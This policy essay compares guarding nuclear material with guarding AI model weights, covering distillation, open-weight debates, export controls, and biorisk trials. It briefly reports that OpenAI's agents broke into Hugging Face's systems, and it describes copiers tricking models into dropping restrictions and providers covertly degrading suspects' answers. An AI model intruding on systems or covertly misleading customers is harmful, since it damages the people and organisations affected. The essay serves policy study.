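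In a memo to federal agencies in April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based actors of distilling US models by using proxy accounts and tricking the models into dropping their restrictions, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Elon Musk has admitted that his own company, xAI, has also distilled rivals' models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

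The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed accusation in September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) from American models since at least late 2024, and they believe the Chinese government probably knew. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They also say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

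The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later versions, and this inconsistency doesn't make the main accusation false. It is still a reason not to rely on any single entry in the list.

The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off a few days after its release and restored it about two weeks before K3 appeared. If the accusation is right, Moonshot probably collected the data in less than three weeks and used it late in training, after K3 had learned most of its general knowledge. Fable 5's answers might then have improved a few skills without accounting for most of K3's ability. Nobody outside Moonshot can say how much weaker K3 would have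 been without that data.

### Why a vault does not stop it

A cap on outgoing data protects a weight file because the file is large. Distillation moves much less data. At four kilobytes an answer, Anthropic's 16 million exchanges come to 64 gigabytes, about a sixteenth of a one-terabyte weight file. Over a connection capped at one megabit a second, the answers would take six days to send, compared with 93 days for the file. A company that sells access to its model also cannot treat outgoing answers as a leak, because customers pay for them.

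A power station sells electricity without giving its customers any uranium, but an AI company's product passes on some of the model's ability. A competitor can use the product to catch up even if the company keeps every copy of the weights locked up. Only a model with no customers, like those in the SL5 Task Force's design, would be safe from this.

Distillation copies only the skills the copier asks about, as far as the copier's own model can learn them. It requires a capable model to start from and the compute to train it further. A terrorist group would rarely have either, but it doesn't need them, because several of the companies accused by the agencies publish their weights. Abilities can pass from a guarded American model to a Chinese one through millions of answers, and then to anyone who downloads the Chinese model, with no theft of weights at any stage.

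If the hosted model refuses to answer questions about making a pathogen, the copier can't train on those answers. But the copy would still gain general skill in reasoning and in planning long tasks, which might help a group that had found the specialised knowledge elsewhere.

### What the owner of a hosted model can do

The owner can try to recognise the copiers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises the signs that the agencies recommend watching for, including accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their limit immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. The agencies also want companies to check customers' identities more strictly.

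Copying is hard to detect from a single account. By Anthropic's figures, copiers made 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each, which a busy programmer might reach in a few months. The pattern appears only when many accounts are examined together, and the copiers divide their requests among the developer's own service, cloud companies and resellers. They also buy access through grey-market intermediaries that hide which country a customer is in. The agencies therefore ask American companies to share what they see, which would raise the antitrust question that AI laboratories already face.

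Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of which belong to copiers, and its detector flags 90 percent of those accounts and 1 percent of the rest. It would flag 21,600 copiers and 99,760 ordinary customers, so more than four in five flagged accounts would be innocent. Closing them all would anger many paying customers.

This may be why the agencies suggest milder steps against suspects. A provider can limit how much reasoning it shows them, vary the style of the answers, or move them to a weaker model without telling them. In confirmed cases, it can alter the answers so that the copier trains on worse data. A wrongly suspected customer would pay for one model and get a worse one without being told, which is hard to defend if the customer works in a hospital. The agencies also report that companies copying models already test answers for signs of tampering and switch to another route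 when a provider blocks them, so these measures may not fool them for long.

Such controls make distillation slower and more expensive. They work best when the company also limits who can use the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos. A company that deals only with approved institutions has few unknown users to monitor, though some contractors still gained access to Mythos Preview without permission in April.

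### The case for publishing weights

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and 21 other organisations signed the first version of the July letter, and CBS News later reported that more than 70 companies had signed, including Google. They argue that startups, universities and public institutions can build on a published model without paying frontier prices or training one themselves. Customers who run their own copy keep control of their data, and no supplier can cut them off. Competition among many developers also keeps prices down. The popularity of open-weight models suggests that these economic benefits are real.

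Their security argument is more relevant to guarding. They write that attackers will use advanced AI whether or not it is legal, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Outsiders can examine an open model for flaws, but a closed one may fail in ways they cannot detect. If a few closed models do most of the world's work, a fault or break-in at one company affects everyone who relies on it.

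In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to go through a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It first tried leading models through their developers' commercial services, but the requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and did in hours what would usually have taken days. None of the attack data, including the passwords and keys in it, left the company.

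A published model was the quickest solution, but a developer could also vet security teams in advance and give them a version with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does with approved institutions for Mythos. That would have helped Hugging Face only if it had enrolled before the break-in, and the filters would still have blocked any smaller company that had not enrolled. Hugging Face makes its living by hosting published models, but it said the episode was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines.

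The intruder did not need published weights, since the agents were OpenAI's own. The incident is therefore evidence that defenders benefit from open models, but not that attackers do.

Dario Amodei, whose company did not sign the letter, replied a few days later. He doubted that publishing weights makes it easier to develop safeguards, writing that it seemed "at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true". Both he and the signatories have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model and Anthropic sells access to its own. The two sides disagree less about ordinary models than this exchange suggests. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic supports publishing models that lack dangerous capabilities, and the question is what to do once the best open models have them.

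### Proposals to limit publication

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international red line against publishing the weights of models with expert-level ability in virology. This narrow rule would not affect most open-weight models. Violations would also be easy to detect, because a developer can't publish a model in secret the way a state can hide an enrichment plant.

By then, however, the harm would already be done, so the rule depends on testing before release. The developer or an outside examiner would have to decide how many virology questions a model must answer as well as a specialist to count as dangerous, and whether answering questions predicts how well it could help a beginner in a laboratory. Because later techniques can make a harmless model dangerous, testers would also have to set the threshold below the level of real danger, which would keep some harmless models from being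 released.

The Centre for Future Generations favours a graded approach to release over a choice between open and closed. A developer might first give a model to a few outside testers, then to paying customers through its own servers, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turned up. This lets the developer look for problems while it can still decide not to publish the weights. But a developer that relies on a quick release to win users would be reluctant to wait.

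Governments have mostly used export controls instead. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, but not, as the law firm Perkins Coie noted, the weights of open models. A company would therefore have needed a licence to send a closed model's weights to one customer abroad, but not to publish them. The Trump administration abandoned the rule a few months later.

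Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. Controlling a published file does little because it is already available worldwide. Officials have more influence over developers before they publish, over the chips and rented servers needed for training, and over foreign customers' access to hosted models. Restricting that access would also hinder distillation, but the legal basis for doing so is unsettled. According to the Harvard Law Review, it is unclear whether a company that answers a foreign user's question has exported anything.

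None of these controls lets Washington stop a Chinese company from publishing a model that it trained in China. American officials have considered restricting Chinese open models and punishing the companies that distil American ones. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* reports that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions. Sanctions might hurt the companies and reduce American businesses' use of their models, but they would hardly hinder a terrorist group, which could download the weights from a server in another country.

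Restricting only American open models would be worse, according to Just Security, because governments, universities and startups that cannot afford closed models would turn to Chinese ones. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes a similar point. It makes no difference to a terrorist group whether a model is American or Chinese, so a rule that binds only American developers gains little while Chinese models are as good. This argument would fail if an American company were about to publish a model clearly more dangerous than any Chinese one.

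Beijing may do more than Washington to limit the supply of published weights. In July 2026 China's commerce ministry was reportedly discussing export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, possibly including limits on sending weights abroad. By late October the government had proposed new controls. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads this as a signal that Beijing could stop the outflow, not as a decision to do so. Xi Jinping had recently restated China's commitment to open-source AI. Beijing probably cares more about protecting its technology than about keeping it from terrorists, but the controls could do both.

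Other countries have reasons both to oppose and to support such restrictions. *A Closing Door on Open Weights*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, links the question to "AI sovereignty", broadly a country's control over the AI it depends on. After the June order against Anthropic, President Macron of France warned at the G7 summit that the United States could hurt foreign economies, and its own AI companies, if it could turn the models off overnight. No government can turn off a published model this way, which appeals to France but worries people concerned with terrorism.

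### Whether weights are speech

In the United States, a licensing rule would also have to survive the First Amendment's protection of free speech, a challenge that controls on plutonium have not had to face. In the 1990s the State Department used its export rules to refuse Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, permission to publish an encryption program. According to Lawfare, a district court held that the program's source code was speech and that the restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a ban imposed before publication.

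Scholars disagree about whether weights resemble Bernstein's code. One side argues that publishing weights is not generally protected, because people write source code for other people to read, whereas a weight file is an enormous list of computer-generated numbers that nobody reads. Another Lawfare article argues that language models are made from expressive material and have a clear claim to be treated as "pure speech". If courts agreed, the government would have to show a compelling reason for any restriction and draft it narrowly, which is the strictest test American courts apply.

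Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open and recommends building speech protections into any licensing system anyway. American courts have usually wanted such systems to have clear criteria, short deadlines and quick review by a judge. A narrow rule about virology could meet these conditions fairly easily, and preventing mass killing is as compelling a reason as a government could offer. A general power to refuse publication of any advanced model would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge.

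### Acting now or after the first attack

Even people who expect trouble from open models disagree about when to act. Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers, like those of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. Astral Codex Ten would go more slowly. It expects open-weight AI to become unsustainable in the long run but opposes a pre-emptive ban, arguing that it would use up political goodwill and fail anyway.

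He reasons that AI will make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. Most biological attacks by non-state groups have killed nobody, so the first AI-assisted ones should be small, and governments will overreact to them as they usually do. He admits the main weakness, which is that such attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so a small attack may not come in time to give a warning.

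For a rough sense of how much timing matters, suppose attempts come at random, on average once every two years, and AI takes T years to go from doubling an attack's deadliness to multiplying it a thousandfold. The chance of no attempt in that period is e^(−T/2), which is 14 percent if T is four years and 61 percent if T is one year. He expects better AI to make attempts more frequent, which would lower these figures. He also thinks hacking will alarm governments sooner than biology does.

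Another problem with his plan is that a ban can't recall models that have already been published. If someone carried out a small attack with a model that had been public for a year, the government could forbid the next release, but the model used in the attack would remain available, and anyone could keep improving it with techniques discovered later. Waiting for such a warning is safe only if every model published before it stays too weak for a larger attack.

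## Estimating how much protection gains, and for how long

No terrorist group has set off a nuclear bomb. This could be because guarding fissile material worked, or because hardly anyone seriously tried.

### Judging the nuclear programmes

There has been no nuclear terrorist attack in the twenty years since Bunn published his model in 2006, but this is only weak evidence about the yearly risk. If the risk had been his 3.4 percent and nobody had improved security, the chance of twenty years without an attack would still have been 0.966^20, or 50 percent. With the security upgrades in his example, the yearly risk is 1.5 percent and the chance is 74 percent. With Mueller's one in three billion, it is practically 100 percent. Twenty years without an attack are therefore only about 1.5 times as likely with the upgrades as without them, and most likely under Mueller's estimate.

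The decades before that are no more informative. Bunn thought there was a reasonably strong case that no group was both able and willing to attempt nuclear terrorism until the late 1980s, when Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda began to take shape. If he is right, the first forty years of the nuclear age would have passed without such an attack however poor security was.

Officials and auditors relied instead on intermediate results, such as counts of buildings with new security systems, countries that had given up their bomb material, and seizures. The count of buildings depends on what "secured" means, which is why GAO disputed the Energy Department's figure of 175. The count of countries is more reliable, since a country with no bomb material can't lose any. Tonnes are a poor measure because a thief needs only one bomb's worth, so, as Bunn points out, a store holding enough for a thousand bombs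 is hardly more dangerous than one holding enough for ten. By that reasoning, emptying one badly guarded research reactor may have reduced the risk more than diluting many tonnes of uranium from well-guarded warheads.

Seizures are the hardest evidence to interpret. Bunn notes that none of the known cases of stolen bomb material seems to have involved a real buyer. Perhaps sellers and terrorists rarely find each other, or perhaps the police don't catch the thieves who already have a buyer.

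A clean record for AI would be just as ambiguous. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* observes that successful biological attacks are extremely rare, and that people who want to commit one seldom have the skills and resources. A decade without an AI-assisted epidemic might therefore have nothing to do with anyone's security measures. Counting smaller incidents doesn't help much either. CTC Sentinel reports that Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. These figures show that violent people use AI, but not how many of the plots would have gone ahead without it. They also can't measure the effect of guarding weights unless someone establishes that a plotter wanted a stronger model and didn't have it.

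So AI also needs intermediate measures. Some carry over from the nuclear programmes, such as the number of sites that hold a model and the results of test attacks on those sites. Another, which has no nuclear counterpart, is the time between a dangerous ability first appearing in a guarded model and appearing in one that anyone can download.

### Bunn's acquisition step applied to weights

A version of Bunn's acquisition step for weights must include downloading a published model that is good enough for the purpose, a route that uranium never had. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates.

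Suppose each attempt to steal or buy a guarded model succeeds 20 percent of the time, the same as the overall figure in Bunn's example. A share s of attempts uses a published model instead and always succeeds. The chance that an attempt obtains a dangerous model is then

P = s + 0.2 × (1 − s)

Better security cuts the 0.2 to 0.1 and does nothing to the first term.

| Share of attempts using a published model | Chance of obtaining a model | Chance after theft success halves | Reduction |
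|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 55% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 91% | 1% |

Better security loses more than a third of its effect if just one attempt in ten uses a published model.

The share s depends on what the groups choose, so it does not stay fixed while a government improves security. Downes and Hobbs made this objection to Bunn's probabilities. A sensible group would not try to steal a model from a data centre if it could download one that was good enough, so s should jump from near 0 to near 1 once such a model is public. Values in between describe a period when published models are adequate for some purposes, perhaps finding software flaws, but not yet for others. Guarding weights has its full effect only until someone publishes an equivalent model.

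That makes the timing of publication more important than the quality of security. Suppose groups make one attempt a year on average, and an equivalent model becomes public six months after the guarded one. Suppose also that attempts succeed 20% of the time before then and every time afterward. Over the first two years, the expected number of successes is 0.5 × 0.2 + 1.5 × 1, or 1.6. Halving the success rate of theft lowers this to 1.55. Delaying publication by another six months lowers it to 1.2, a reduction eight times as large.

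This calculation is too optimistic because it assumes a theft helps only the thief. A thief, or an employee acting out of conviction, can post the weights publicly, which raises s to 1 for everybody at once. In the example, a leak on the first day raises the expected number of successes from 1.6 to 2. Guarding weights well enough to stop leakers therefore preserves the whole delay, which may be worth more than stopping the terrorists' own attempts.

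AI agents may be able to rebuild a protected model without anyone stealing or publishing it. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether agents can re-create specialised biology models, such as those that design molecules, from limited public information. Some developers publish only part of a tool's method or data, to protect its commercial value or to limit misuse. If an agent can fill in the rest, securing the weights protects much less than their owner thinks.

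Uranium doesn't go out of date the way AI weights do. The half-life of U-235 is about 700 million years, so a kilogram stolen in 1992 would be as useful to a bomb-maker today as it was then. If its alarms still work, a storeroom that Americans helped to secure in 1996 is therefore still protecting material that could be used in a bomb.

### From a model to an attack

Bunn's formula has two more steps after acquisition, building the bomb and delivering it. He notes that halving the chance of success at any of the three steps halves the chance that an attempt ends in an attack. For AI, halving the chance of success after acquisition still halves the danger, whatever the value of s. When nine attempts in ten use a published model, halving theft success reduces the danger by 1 percent, while halving the chance that someone who has a model can do anything terrible with it reduces it by 50 percent.

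Model weights are not themselves a weapon, and how much they help someone make one has to be measured. The best evidence so far comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports on 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. They were given eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, where they worked alone with harmless materials on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had the internet with all AI tools blocked. The other had the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off.

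The core sequence was to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce the harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

The AI group did somewhat better on intermediate steps, leading at 21 of the 22 the researchers monitored. In cell culture, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit and even slight harm, but a tenfold boost is very unlikely for these models and these people.

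The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. They calculated that with so few finishers, a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real group would have to get for itself, and split the work into separate tasks. Both made the work easier than it would be in reality. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues say the result isn't suitable as an estimate of the worst case.

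A later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks suggests that the result reflects the limits of 2025 models more than the limits of AI help in general. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, looked at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces and method before doing any lab work. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but the notebooks showed that many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, a rate of 41 percent rather than the 21 percent calculated from all 56.

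If better advice had given a sound plan to all 60 people who requested materials, and 41 percent of them had then succeeded, 25 people would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who planned well may also have been better at the hands-on work. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants.

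The remaining obstacle is practical skill, which biologists call tacit knowledge because people learn it by doing. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and SecureBio colleagues argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. The trial gives their argument some support. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard, because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the group without AI managed it. But nearly everyone failed the later tasks, even though they had been simplified.

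Developers have become more cautious as their models have improved. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. That is a much weaker claim than having observed such help, and the evidence for it comes largely from written tests. On one set of 322 questions about troubleshooting virus experiments, expert virologists averaged 22 percent on the portions they took, while the latest models scored between 55 and 61 percent on their own. Novices working with models scored 28 percent, which was better than the experts but only about half what the models scored alone. As in the laboratory, people using the models got much less out of them than the models could do.

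That loss would shrink if the model did more of the work itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test, reported by OpenAI, of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's model can carry out alone, using benign organisms as stand-ins. A simulation leaves out spills and contaminated dishes, and a terrorist group would need automated equipment to use the model this way. Still, if a model could direct machines to do the lab work, a trial in which undergraduates did it clumsily would be much less reassuring.

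Once someone has the model, attacking a computer system takes far fewer steps, because there are no cells to keep alive and the model's output can itself be the attack. The laboratory trial is therefore no reason to worry less about stolen models that are good at hacking, for which the chance that possession leads to harm is presumably much higher.

Terrorists may not bother to use AI models. Adam Hadley writes in CTC Sentinel that sceptics expect generative AI to make terrorists more efficient without transforming what they do, and note that such groups have usually preferred tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt. He agrees with most of this but draws the opposite conclusion, because a downloaded model that nobody can observe now fits that description.

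### After a loss

When someone steals uranium, the police have an object to look for. Bunn thought the odds of finding it were poor but proposed ways to improve them. Officers could pose as buyers and sellers, governments could offer rewards and run tip lines, and likely transit countries could train special units. Stings would also make real sellers afraid of real buyers. A sting could also catch someone selling stolen weights, and might alert the developer to the theft, but it could not bring back copies already sold.

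Unlike the owner of stolen uranium, a developer whose model weights are stolen still has a copy. It can run the model to find software flaws and report them to the makers, so that they can be repaired before the thief exploits them. It can also check what the model tells a beginner about dangerous organisms and pass the answers to the companies that sell the ingredients. These steps don't recover the stolen file, but they make it less useful to the thief.

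This works only if the developer notices the theft and admits it quickly, and a company has commercial reasons to keep quiet. The repairs also take time, while the thief can start work the same day. Prompt reporting of stolen weights would therefore provide some of the protection that a search provides after uranium is stolen.

### Preparing during the delay

The same repairs could begin before any weights are lost. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) proposes this as a complement to limiting the spread of AI. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI ability at a given level of spread. In Bunn's terms, adaptation acts on the steps after acquisition.

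Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, built a strategy around the idea in 2025. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she responds to Hendrycks and colleagues. She accepts their premise that AI could make mass-casualty attacks much easier and that someone will try one, but she objects to the goal of indefinitely keeping dangerous models from spreading.

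Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed ability. A frontier policy, such as limiting how many companies can build the largest computing clusters, can follow the frontier as it moves. A policy aimed at a fixed ability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox, has to control something that becomes cheaper every year. Protection against terrorists is a policy of this second kind. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept falling. Inspectors could begin by watching the big enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anybody with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective.

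Toner's alternative is to treat the time before a public equivalent of the guarded model appears as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. In that time, governments could help power grid and hospital operators repair their systems, screen orders for synthetic DNA, fund vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, and stockpile masks. Toner says she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these as sketches.

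The buffer's value depends on when work on defences starts. Suppose the defences take two years to put in place, and an equivalent of the guarded model becomes public after six months. If work begins when the ability first appears, the world is exposed for 18 months. If it begins when the equivalent is published, exposure lasts the full 24 months, and guarding the model has postponed the dangerous period without shortening it. Forecasting the ability a year in advance and starting work then would leave only six months of exposure. In this example, an extra month of forecasting reduces exposure as much as an extra month of secure storage.

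Toner supports both limited delays, including the current practice of keeping the newest models private while open equivalents follow months or years later, and continued company trials like the one in Boston. She thought the buffer for models that can help novices create known pathogens had already begun when she wrote.

Progress since then has been slow. Her example of DNA screening came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In November 2026, Homeland Security Newswire listed a report in Science that the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, to "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts. If one fairly simple measure takes years, the four to eight months by which open models currently trail closed ones can't be enough time for such measures.

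Toner admits that her strategy may fail. A new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, or the defences could prove too hard to install. If several new threats arrived within a few years, she writes, she wouldn't like our chances. She claims only that making the most of each buffer is a better use of effort than restricting access.

### Resilience instead of restriction

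Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are more opposed to guarding. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they advise policymakers to reject nonproliferation, meaning any policy that tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They recommend resilience instead, meaning a society's ability to deal with harm when it occurs.

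Their two main reasons are that restriction is unenforceable, because the knowledge needed to build models is widespread and malicious people ignore licences, and that it is brittle, because everything depends on a single barrier. If the weights leak, or somebody finds a much cheaper way to train, a society that relied on the barrier has no other defence. Their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, compares this reliance to a dam that does more damage when it breaks.

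Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is software security. Tools that find flaws automatically have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Attackers could use them, but the companies that wrote the software had better access to their own code and ran the tools first. Defenders improved their products instead of restricting the tools. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the transition was painful, and that in the early years of the internet 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They also fear that schools, hospitals and power grids are under-defended now.

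The example suits software better than disease. A company can patch a million computers overnight, but a vaccine needs testing, manufacture and people willing to take it. For biology, Narayanan and Kapoor point to the steps between knowledge and harm, such as obtaining materials and equipment, where screening would hinder an attacker with or without AI. Their answer is reasonable and fits the laboratory evidence, but it would weaken if later models also helped people through those steps.

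People who favour guarding can accept much of this and still want to protect the weights. Building resilience takes years, and guarding provides some of that time, even if only a few months per model. The dam comparison also assumes that a society with a barrier neglects everything else. That can happen, but guarding a few companies' servers doesn't stop a health ministry from buying masks. According to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, RAND advises that no single safeguard is enough and that governments should combine access restrictions with screening, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response.

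Another reply is that resilience is hard for governments to achieve, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. It requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies and private bodies, and they describe the American federal government as not well known for competence at such tasks. A plan that depends on thousands of hospitals and utilities isn't obviously more reliable than one that depends on a handful of AI companies. But it would fail more gradually, because one careless hospital doesn't expose the others in the way that one careless AI company exposes everyone.

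The deepest disagreement is about how fast AI will progress. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from a group that forecasts AI progress, predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and will surpass any calculated limit on its abilities. If that is right, a society that adapts at its usual pace will be too late. But such progress would also reach the public sooner through published models, so the delay gained by guarding weights would shrink along with the time to prepare. Rapid progress strengthens the case for guarding the newest models mainly if trailing developers don't speed up too.

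### What each approach costs

The American effort to secure nuclear material abroad cost around $1 billion a year in the mid-2000s. Narayanan and Kapoor also count the rest of the nonproliferation system, including its treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and they call the toll enormous. Governments had to build that system only once, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect controls on AI to need tightening every few years, because each new generation of cheap models would fall outside the previous rules.

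That criticism applies to some forms of control much more than others. Protecting the weights of a few leading models against terrorists costs the companies money and inconveniences their researchers, but it takes nothing from the public, who never had access to the weights. Preventing everyone else from publishing an equivalent model is much more burdensome. It involves licences for releasing models, limits on research, and the loss of cheap tools for hospitals and small firms that would never misuse them. Yet the calculation with s suggests that delaying publication would provide most of the extra protection. A government can therefore easily have the leading models' weights guarded, but this protects the public only until someone else publishes an equivalent.

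Adaptation costs public money but restricts few people. Britain has a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative, which includes a new AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Hindustan Times. Part of the lab's job is to speed up research on new medicines, so not all of this money goes to protection. But the £165 million would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of an epidemic costing £1 trillion by about 0.017 percentage points. Stocks of masks and better disease monitoring would also help against natural epidemics, so money spent on them wouldn't be wasted if fears about AI turned out to be exaggerated. Better security for a model's weights would be less useful in that case, apart from protecting the company's investment.

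Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, propose a way to pay for the adaptation. They think controls modelled on nuclear safeguards are no longer sufficient now that people can run capable models on their own hardware, so they borrow from climate policy instead. They would tax AI products according to how much each could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and spend the revenue on monitoring and prevention. Companies could reduce their tax by building tools that help defenders, much as polluters can buy carbon offsets.

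Taxing the risk would require measuring it, and Pan and Cheng concede that it may be impossible to calculate exactly. Carbon dioxide is easier to tax because a tonne is the same everywhere. The Boston trial needed 153 people and eight weeks to produce an estimate of 1.4, with a range from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling, and the models it tested were out of date by the time the results appeared. A company that gives its weights away also has no sales to tax. For developers in countries that refuse to join, Pan and Cheng suggest tariffs and moderate export controls, which would again raise the question of who controls the chips.
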